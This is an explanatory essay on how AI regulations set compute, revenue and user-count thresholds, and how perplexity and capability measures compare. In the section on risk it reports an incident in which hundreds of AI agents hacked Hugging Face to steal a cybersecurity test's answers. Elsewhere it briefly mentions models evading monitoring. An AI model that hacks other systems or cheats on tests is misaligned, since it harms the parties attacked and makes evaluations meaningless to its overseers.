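The closest thing to a documented reason is in the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, before the order. These applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then released. A threshold of 10^26 operations suited the same purpose. Heim and Koessler describe the order's thresholds as designed to capture future models, and they report that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. But the order doesn't link its threshold to the commitments, and it cites no evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations.

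The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, probably because biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, and a model that can only design proteins might still help someone make a pathogen. This explanation is also inferred. By July 2024, researchers estimated that one model had already crossed the threshold, so it did not cover only future models.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in Brussels

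The European negotiators left a better record, though it consists mostly of drafts. In autumn 2023 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were discussing extra duties for "very capable" models and how to identify them. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from that October, opposed using computing power to identify such models. It argues that two models trained with the same number of operations are not equally safe if one developer checks the training data carefully and tests the model for safety repeatedly, and the other does neither.

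Google also argued that more computing power means more capability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and these keep changing. It wanted regulators to test what models can do, much as they crash-test cars instead of inspecting how the factory built them. The objection was reasonable, although Google had an interest in the outcome because it was training its own very large model, Gemini. The paper also acknowledges that suitable tests were not yet commonly established, so the negotiators had few alternatives to a computing threshold for a law they hoped to finish within weeks.

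A draft dated November 28 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) set the threshold at 10^26, as in the American order. It also presumed that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market. Eight days later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) reduced the computing threshold to 10^25 and dropped the presumption about users. The negotiators reached a political agreement that week. Neither draft explains the change.

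The Commission explained the threshold a few days after the deal, in questions and answers that appear in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It said that the threshold "captures the currently most advanced GPAI [general-purpose AI] models", which it identified as GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The Commission considered it reasonable to give the developers of these models extra duties because the models could pose systemic risks and nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough.

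This argument depends on 10^25 operations separating the most advanced models from the rest, and on those models being poorly understood. It doesn't depend on any particular relation between 10^25 and harm. Both conditions held in December 2023, but either could stop holding without any change in the law. The preamble to the final Act sets a stricter standard in Recital 111, under which, as the European Commission publishes it, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The questions and answers contain no evidence that 10^25 is a strong predictor, and describe computing power only as "a first proxy" for capability.

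People outside the negotiations agreed about which models the threshold would apply to. Deutsch (2023), in *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, reported experts' view that only GPT-4 would automatically meet it. The article also gave the threshold in operations per second, which would have made it a measure of speed. The law professor Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, thought the number was too high because only GPT-4 and perhaps a few other models exceeded it. The Commission gave the same reason in favor of the number.

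### Later explanations for the European figure

The most likely reason the negotiators lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is that the higher figure would have contradicted the rest of the text. The drafts defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. With a threshold of 10^26, none of the most advanced models on the market would have been presumed to have such capabilities, while at least one met the threshold of 10^25. This explanation fits the drafts and the Commission's later statement, but neither confirms it.

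Another possible motive was to protect European companies. Deutsch reported that France and Germany had worried about the effect of heavy regulation on Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European developers. The threshold spared them at first because only GPT-4 exceeded it. But lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 made it more likely that they would have to comply later, so this motive can't explain the change. It may have mattered more afterwards, since Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that both countries wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

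Heim and Koessler offered a more general explanation in 2024. They divided models into those above the current frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations), those at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26), and those below it (10^24 to 10^25). Models above the frontier are the most likely to have capabilities that nobody expected. Models at the frontier may already show warning signs, and a government may want to check their developers' assurances. Including models below the frontier gives a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. On this account, the American order covered the first group, and the EU's rules covered the first two.

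Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The EU requires developers above its threshold to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The American order required only reports, yet its threshold was ten times higher. European legislators may have been more worried about missing a dangerous model, or may have relied on developers' right to contest the presumption. Neither reason appears in the drafts.

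The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* has since explained that the Commission can update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced. If the purpose is to single out the most advanced models, the real criterion is a model's rank among its competitors, and 10^25 was an estimate of where the top of the ranking began in 2023.

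### Two more European figures

The AI Act places lighter duties on developers of all general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the model and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission therefore also needed a way to decide which models count as general-purpose. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, describes this as an indicative criterion, higher than the one the Commission first suggested. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) gives the figure in the April 2025 consultation draft as 10^22.

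The threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations for general-purpose models comes from an earlier figure of a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The December 2023 compromise suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could be general enough to qualify, and that figure remained in the preamble of the final Act. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data, and that a model of about a billion parameters trained on a substantial data set would typically reach 10^23. The Commission preferred a single number, which developers can estimate, to a list of tasks that a general-purpose model should be able to do.

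A billion parameters corresponds only loosely to 10^23 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data), so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations only after about 17 trillion tokens. With one trillion tokens it reaches 6 × 10^21, which is below even the April draft's threshold. A model with ten billion parameters needs about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 10^23. The Commission's figure therefore excludes many models with a billion parameters.

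The Commission made exceptions to the threshold. A model above 10^23 does not count as general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, sharpens images, forecasts the weather or plays games. Exceeding the threshold prompts an assessment of whether the model is general, based on what it can do.

The European value also happens to equal the American threshold for biological models, which was meant to find specialized models that might be dangerous. The European threshold instead helps to identify general-purpose models.

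Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

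The European Commission says its approach lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The evidence available at the time supports this. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the computing power used in the original training. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, noted that when the Commission's AI Office consulted on the one-third rule, it knew of no modification that crossed the threshold for systemic risk.

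The Commission also expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. That is a reason to ignore small modifications, but it doesn't show why the fraction should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. Computing power also doesn't always indicate how much a modification matters, since a developer can remove a model's safeguards using very little. The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

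### How other lawmakers copied 10^26

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used the executive order's figure of 10^26 but with much heavier consequences. A developer would have needed a written safety plan, the ability to shut the model down, and regular outside audits. The bill also treated a model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. That is 30% of 10^26, close to the fraction the EU later chose, although the EU's figure varies with the size of the original model instead of being fixed.

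Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection applied equally to the new law, but SB 53 requires much less of developers, mainly that they publish information and report incidents.

| Rule | Computing threshold | What crossing it triggers |
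|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the government on training plans, security and red-team tests |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26, if training also cost more than $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits |
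| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from the largest companies |
| New York RAISE Act (in effect from 2027) | 10^26 | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours, for large developers |
| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act (2026) | 10^26 | Duties to assess and reduce risks and to respond to safety incidents |

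California, New York and South Korea copied the general threshold but not the biological one. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have been subject to the executive order but falls well below the threshold in all three places.

Copying a threshold is somewhat useful because a developer that must comply in several places can do one calculation for all of them. In October 2023, no known model had used 10^26 operations in training, so a rule with that threshold applied only to future models. But that was no longer true by the time most of these laws passed. Outside estimates put a few models above the threshold by 2025, so SB 53 applied to existing products from the start.

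The copies have also outlasted the original, which was only a placeholder. California's at least comes with a yearly review.

### The thresholds in dollars

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated how much a developer would have to spend to cross each threshold. He assumed that the developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each, and that each chip achieves 40% of its maximum speed of about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. One chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million.

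Clark added 50% to cover bugs and other failures during training. This gave about $10.4 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. As a check, he repeated the calculation for 10^26 with the older A100 and got $119 million before adding anything for failures.

These figures are now out of date, and even in 2024 they were too low for many developers. Many were using 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 runs at about half the speed, and that alone would double the cost of 10^25 operations to about $21 million. The European Commission estimated the cost at tens of millions of euros. All of these figures leave out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of running the model afterwards.

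Applying the same method to Nvidia's newer B200, which performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, gives a rough update. At an assumed rent of $3 to $5 an hour, with Clark's other assumptions unchanged, 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million to $12 million and 10^26 would cost about $70 million to $116 million. These figures are close to Clark's because the new chip is more than twice as fast but also costs more to rent.

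By Clark's method, training a model with 10^23 operations cost only about $100,000 in 2024. The EU's lighter duties can therefore apply to small companies and university laboratories, and so can the one-third rule if they heavily modify a small model. Clark thought even the threshold for systemic risk would affect more companies than the EU's legislators expected. He reasoned that few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent $10 million, and he guessed that Mistral was already among them.

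SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. By Clark's figures, the two conditions were almost equivalent in 2024. If computing became cheaper, smaller developers could afford 10^26 operations, but the $100 million condition would keep them outside the law. Laws that use 10^26 alone lack this protection, though some reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

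## Whether training compute still picks out the right models

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations date from 2023, when developers improved their models mostly by using more computing power for pre-training. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, and a count of training operations reflects some of these poorly or not at all.

### The argument for a compute threshold

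Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for counting training operations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models tend to pose greater risks.
3. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and outsiders can check the figure.
4. No other measure tracks risk and is also available so early and so cheaply.
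5. A compute threshold is therefore the best first filter for finding models that need a closer look.

More capable models are riskier partly because many skills have both good and bad uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them or the people who exploit them. People also rely on capable models for more of their work, so a failure does more damage. Outsiders can check how much compute a developer has used because the companies that rent out chips can measure it without seeing how the developer's model works. Developers can't easily evade the threshold, since training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. Because compute costs money, most small developers stay below the threshold.

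Heim and Koessler reach a modest conclusion. They want the threshold to let regulators see what developers are building and to make companies invest in understanding the risks. It could also require precautions, as long as developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Showing that compute sometimes misclassifies a model therefore doesn't refute their argument, because a first filter only has to do better than the other measures available at that stage.

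Heim and Koessler reply along these lines to Hooker (2024), who questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They accept some of these difficulties, but think the criticism overlooks the threshold's role as a filter and misdescribes existing laws. Their reply answers the complaint that compute is a crude proxy well, but it is weaker on obsolescence, because a filter also stops working if compute becomes too weakly related to capability.

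### More capability from the same compute

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. Suppose the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations using about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold.

The compute needed for any particular capability has fallen. Heim and Koessler regard this as a gradual drift that regulators can correct by updating the threshold. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that developers have tended to put the savings into larger models instead of using less compute. The most capable models have therefore usually remained among those trained with the most compute.

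The gains may also be smaller for small models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An estimate of progress based on the largest models would then overstate how much a university laboratory can achieve with a small budget.

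Training after pre-training is a bigger problem for the threshold. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that improvements at this stage could add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold.

Developers have since relied much more on these improvements, especially reinforcement learning. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests of AI models. From April 2024 the score rose almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years. Epoch AI notes that this speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reinforcement learning and of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing doesn't prove that they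 caused the speedup.

Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and capability because they use more compute after training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, an early reasoning model. They show that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rises with both the compute used in training and the compute used in answering. Two customers with the same model can therefore get different levels of capability from it, depending on how much computing each pays for, but a law that counts only training operations treats both cases alike.

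*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) concluded that lawmakers had built their rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs would drive progress, and that this assumption might be failing, as there was growing evidence that pre-training was "hitting a wall". Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 support this for the period up to late 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the company's pre-training results hardly changed for nearly three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But they improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, so if there was a wall, OpenAI has got past it.

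More training compute still makes a model more capable if everything else stays the same. But other factors now vary so much that two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in capability.

### From capability to risk

A specialized model can be dangerous without much training compute. Heim and Koessler concede this and leave such models partly to other regulation, which is reasonable only where that regulation exists. The laws in California, New York and South Korea have no lower threshold for biological models, so they rely on some other rule to cover those trained with little compute.

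Erben and colleagues note that a worrying capability may also matter less once people have built defenses, perhaps with the help of other AI models. For example, a cyberattack tool is less of a threat after software companies have used similar tools to find and fix flaws in their products. Training compute doesn't reflect these defenses or how many people use the model, which is why some proposals add thresholds based on a model's reach.

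Even when a compute threshold identifies the right model, the duties it triggers may not cover what goes wrong. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that in 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on August 10, a California official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A lower compute threshold would not have settled whether the law required a report. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds that far from clear because three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death.

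### Counting, checking and loopholes

Developers can work out training compute from either the chips they used or the size of the model and its training data. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the same total for a model with 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

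Erben and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report both figures, because a large gap between them could reveal a false declaration. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An honest developer with a better training method would also attract suspicion, so unusually good performance can only justify further questions. Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Detecting them might require cloud companies to identify large customers, regulators to keep a register of big computing clusters, or employees to report violations.

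Advice about which operations to count has changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, that later training adds little to the total, and that remeasuring the total after every adjustment is impractical. A year later Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of the model a developer releases, unless a stated criterion excludes it. According to the study, its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models spread.

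A broad definition closes some loopholes, but distillation is difficult to account for under any definition. In distillation, a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations, uses another 10^24 to generate training data with it, and trains a small model on that data with 2 × 10^24. If the law counts only the data generation and the small model's own training, the total is 3 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, even though the small model may have acquired much of the large one's ability. If the law also counts the large model's training, the total is 5.3 × 10^25, but then every model trained on the large one's output exceeds the threshold, including very weak ones.

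A developer can also stay below a threshold by training less and using more compute when the model answers questions. Erben and colleagues give guidance for several techniques but expect new ones to cause the same problems. They warn that any precise definition gives developers a reason to choose a design that satisfies its wording but defeats its purpose.

The timing of notification raises similar difficulties. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows, about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, that a model will cross the threshold. They recommend a first notice to the regulator when the developer has committed the computing power, and more detail once training is complete. This works for a single planned run, but it is less clear when a developer should give notice if it keeps training the same model and releases a new version every few weeks.

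### Which models the threshold should cover

Regulators may want a threshold to keep covering models above a certain level of capability, or to cover only the most advanced models, whatever those can do. Over time, these two goals require opposite changes to the threshold.

Suppose again that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. Suppose also that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported in 2024. After two years, a regulator who wants to keep covering the same capabilities would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24. One who wants to keep covering only models near the frontier would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10^26, which is 144 times the lowered threshold.

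Erben and colleagues think the compute threshold should target the frontier, meaning the top 10 to 20 models, rather than a fixed level of capability. They think regulators will find it increasingly hard to track a fixed level of capability through compute, and that a regulator can properly examine only a limited number of models. In 2025 they judged that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covered too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP.

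They also propose two ways to keep the threshold up to date. Regulators could review it twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Or they could set it at a fraction of the largest known training run, for example a tenth, so that if the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Such a threshold would adjust automatically, but developers could not be sure of it in advance, because a competitor's announcement might change it. It would also depend on companies disclosing their largest runs. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the general trend in large models instead of a single run, which would make it less erratic.

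Covering a fixed number of models suits a regulator with limited staff, but a dangerous model doesn't become safer because 20 better ones have appeared. The approach makes most sense if society adapts to each generation of models before the next arrives, or if the main purpose is to learn early about new capabilities.

The recommended threshold of 10^26 operations already seems too high to cover some frontier models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases "considerably less". According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Another commenter quotes McCandlish as saying that this applies to most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including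 ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The commenter thinks that the most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26, its presumption would therefore have missed some of the year's most capable models, although the Commission could still have designated them individually. SB 53 already has that threshold, so on these figures many Claude models don't trigger its transparency report requirement. A threshold of 10^25 would include any of them that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It would also cover older and weaker models, but that matters less for a trigger than for a limit.

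The disclosure also matters for treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN fears that if leading models need so little compute, clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission would soon tell EU countries about an update to the systemic-risk threshold, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines still use 10^25. The Anthropic figures are a reason to be cautious about raising the threshold.

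### Capability tests and effective compute

Heim and Koessler agree that other measures track risk better than training compute. Capability tests track it most closely, since they show what a model can do after reinforcement learning and with as much computing per answer as the testers allow. But the tests come too late to serve as a first filter, and testers may underestimate a model if they allow too little computing or don't know how to get the best from it.

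Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. If a new method needs a third as many operations as an older one for the same result, a run of 10^25 operations with the new method counts as 3 × 10^25. Somebody has to estimate this adjustment, and Erben and colleagues call the necessary experiments prohibitively expensive. They ask whether regulators could fund some themselves. A regulator would also need a different adjustment for each size of model because, as Davidson points out, a method that is four times as efficient in a large run may give almost no benefit in a small one.

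### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a different metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. In general, for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

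perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

OpenAI reports the logarithm of its models' perplexity, which is the same as their loss, on its own internal source code, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

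One clear advantage of perplexity over a count of operations is that it reflects better pre-training methods. A developer that reaches the same result with a third of the compute gets the same score. An employee of METR, an organization that tests AI models, makes this argument in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a whole phrase a probability of 1/16. A model that divides the phrase into two tokens has a perplexity of 4, while one that divides it into four has a perplexity of 2, although it predicted the phrase no better. Scoring by characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but companies would still have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

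A lower perplexity also doesn't guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models each answer ten two-option questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on nine questions and 1% on the tenth. The second gives it 70% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. The first model gets nine right and the second gets eight, but the second has the lower perplexity (1.60 against 1.74) because perplexity heavily penalizes a confident mistake.

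The main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees serious drawbacks in using it for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

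| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

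Kaplan also objects that developers could respond to a limit by adjusting the training data or the test format to change the reported loss. Kaplan thinks a limit would also give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Nobody has a theory of which capabilities appear at which level of perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart those capabilities would appear. Companies could use the chart to compare the next model with earlier ones, but anyone who set a limit of 0.70 would be guessing what a model at that level can do.

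Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry him than compute or perplexity are. But developers can measure them only once they have a model to test, so regulators who want to know about a training run before it starts would still have to ask how much compute it will use.

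## Thresholds counted in users, revenue, deaths and damage

Lawmakers also set thresholds for a model's number of users, its developer's revenue, and the deaths and damage it might cause. The user thresholds have precedents in EU law on online platforms, where legislators explained the purpose of counting users.

### 10,000 business users

The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 operations. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the criteria listed in Annex XIII of the AI Act. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's market because of its reach. The Commission must presume such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another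 criterion is the number of registered end users, but the annex gives no figure for it.

The AI Act doesn't explain the 10,000. It probably comes from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a competition law for the largest technology companies, which uses the same figure. That law imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a service is such a route if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if its service has met both user thresholds in each of the last three years and the company has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion.

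The reasoning is in the law's preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union. When very many businesses depend on one service to reach very many customers, its owner can influence their operations to its own advantage. An app developer who can reach most phone owners only through one app store has to accept that store's terms. The argument depends on both numbers, because a store with few customers has little power over developers.

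According to the preamble, each figure should represent a "substantive percentage" of the people or businesses concerned. The end-user figure does, since 45 million is about 10% of the EU's population. The business figure is harder to defend, because the EU has more than 20 million businesses, and even if only a million of them used such services, 10,000 would be 1%.

The exact values seem to have mattered little. The European Commission's *DMA Proposal* set figures, but it says the policy options compared beforehand had left the level of the thresholds open "for political consideration". In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report Annexes* (2020), officials compared a version covering some 5 to 7 companies with one covering 10 to 15. When they adjusted the values slightly after collecting more data, the number of companies in each version stayed the same. The companies they had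 in mind were evidently well clear of the thresholds, so somewhat different values would have covered the same ones. Choosing a threshold this way is sound, but only as long as there is a wide gap between the large cases and the rest.

Little of this justification applies to AI models. In the Digital Markets Act, a business user uses the service to provide goods or services to end users. A law firm that pays for a model to summarize contracts doesn't reach its clients through the model, and can switch to a competitor's. A company that has built its customer service on one model is closer to the app developer, but Annex XIII counts both. It also counts registered users instead of active ones, so it includes firms that signed up once and never came back. And it uses the threshold of 10,000 business users without the Digital Markets Act's additional requirement of 45 million end users.

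The concern has changed too, from unfair terms of business to large-scale harm. The presumption has only a mild effect, though, because it settles just one of several criteria that the Commission has to consider, and the Commission can still decide that the model poses no systemic risk. A threshold of 10,000 business users is harmless enough as a reason to take a closer look, but it needs its own justification.

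### 45 million end users

The 45 million figure also appears in the Digital Services Act, a 2022 companion law on illegal content and harm to society. Online platforms and search engines with at least that many average monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create. Prighter's *Recital 76*, a copy of the relevant part of the preamble, calls 45 million an "operational threshold" equivalent to 10% of the population. The reason given is that a service used by a significant share of the population may have a disproportionate effect on society.

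The 45 million represents 10% of the EU's population, so the law requires the Commission to adjust it if the population changes by 5% from its 2020 level, or about 22 million people. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million. Another country should also borrow the percentage rather than the 45 million. A country of 30 million people that copied the 45 million could never designate any service, while 10% would give it a threshold of 3 million.

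The European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) concludes that the threshold is "well calibrated". By then the Commission had designated 23 platforms and two search engines, more than it had estimated, ranging from social media to app stores. It had also designated the shopping sites Temu and Shein within about a year of their opening to outside sellers in the EU. This is good evidence that the threshold finds large services quickly, but not that harm becomes systemic when a service reaches around 10% of the EU population instead of 5% or 20%. To test that, the Commission would have to compare services above and below the threshold, and those below it don't have to produce the same risk assessments.

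The threshold now applies to an AI product. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the discussion site Reddit and the games platform Roblox as very large platforms. All three have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors, users' mental well-being and elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Reddit declared 57.2 million users and Roblox 46.6 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Roblox was less than 4% above the 45 million threshold and would have fallen below a threshold of 50 million.

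The figure of 159.1 million ChatGPT users counts only people who use its search function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, which does not necessarily involve a web search. Whether the DSA's duties extend to chat is unsettled, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also think ChatGPT could eventually become a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which covers search engines but not generative AI as such.

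The threshold of 45 million users transfers to AI better than the threshold of 10,000 because the concern behind it is nearly the same for chatbots. Legislators worried about services that shape what a large part of the population reads, and a chatbot that answers questions about an election does that as much as a search engine does.

### Measuring a model's reach

Röttger and colleagues consider how the Commission could take reach into account for AI models themselves. They focus on harms that arise only when many people use the same model. For example, a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it would have a trivial effect on one user, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable.

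They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article it wrote doesn't. If readers counted too, nearly everyone on the internet would count toward the reach of every major model.

The measurement would work as follows:

1. Each company that makes a model available, whether or not it developed the model, counts the people who send it more than N requests in a month. N should be above 1, to leave out people who tried the model once.
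2. For an app or website, the company counts registered users, plus internet addresses for users who don't register. For an API, a connection through which other companies' software can use the model, it counts account holders.
3. Companies whose total number of users exceeds a reporting threshold send the figures to the regulator every month.
4. The regulator adds up the figures for each model and compares the total with a second threshold, which determines whether reach counts toward systemic risk.

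The third step needs many companies to report because developers sell access to their models to other companies, which have users of their own. Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot on another company's model and has 300,000 users. The model's developer counts one customer, the start-up. If the start-up reports too, the regulator gets a total of 300,001, which is close enough to the real number of users.

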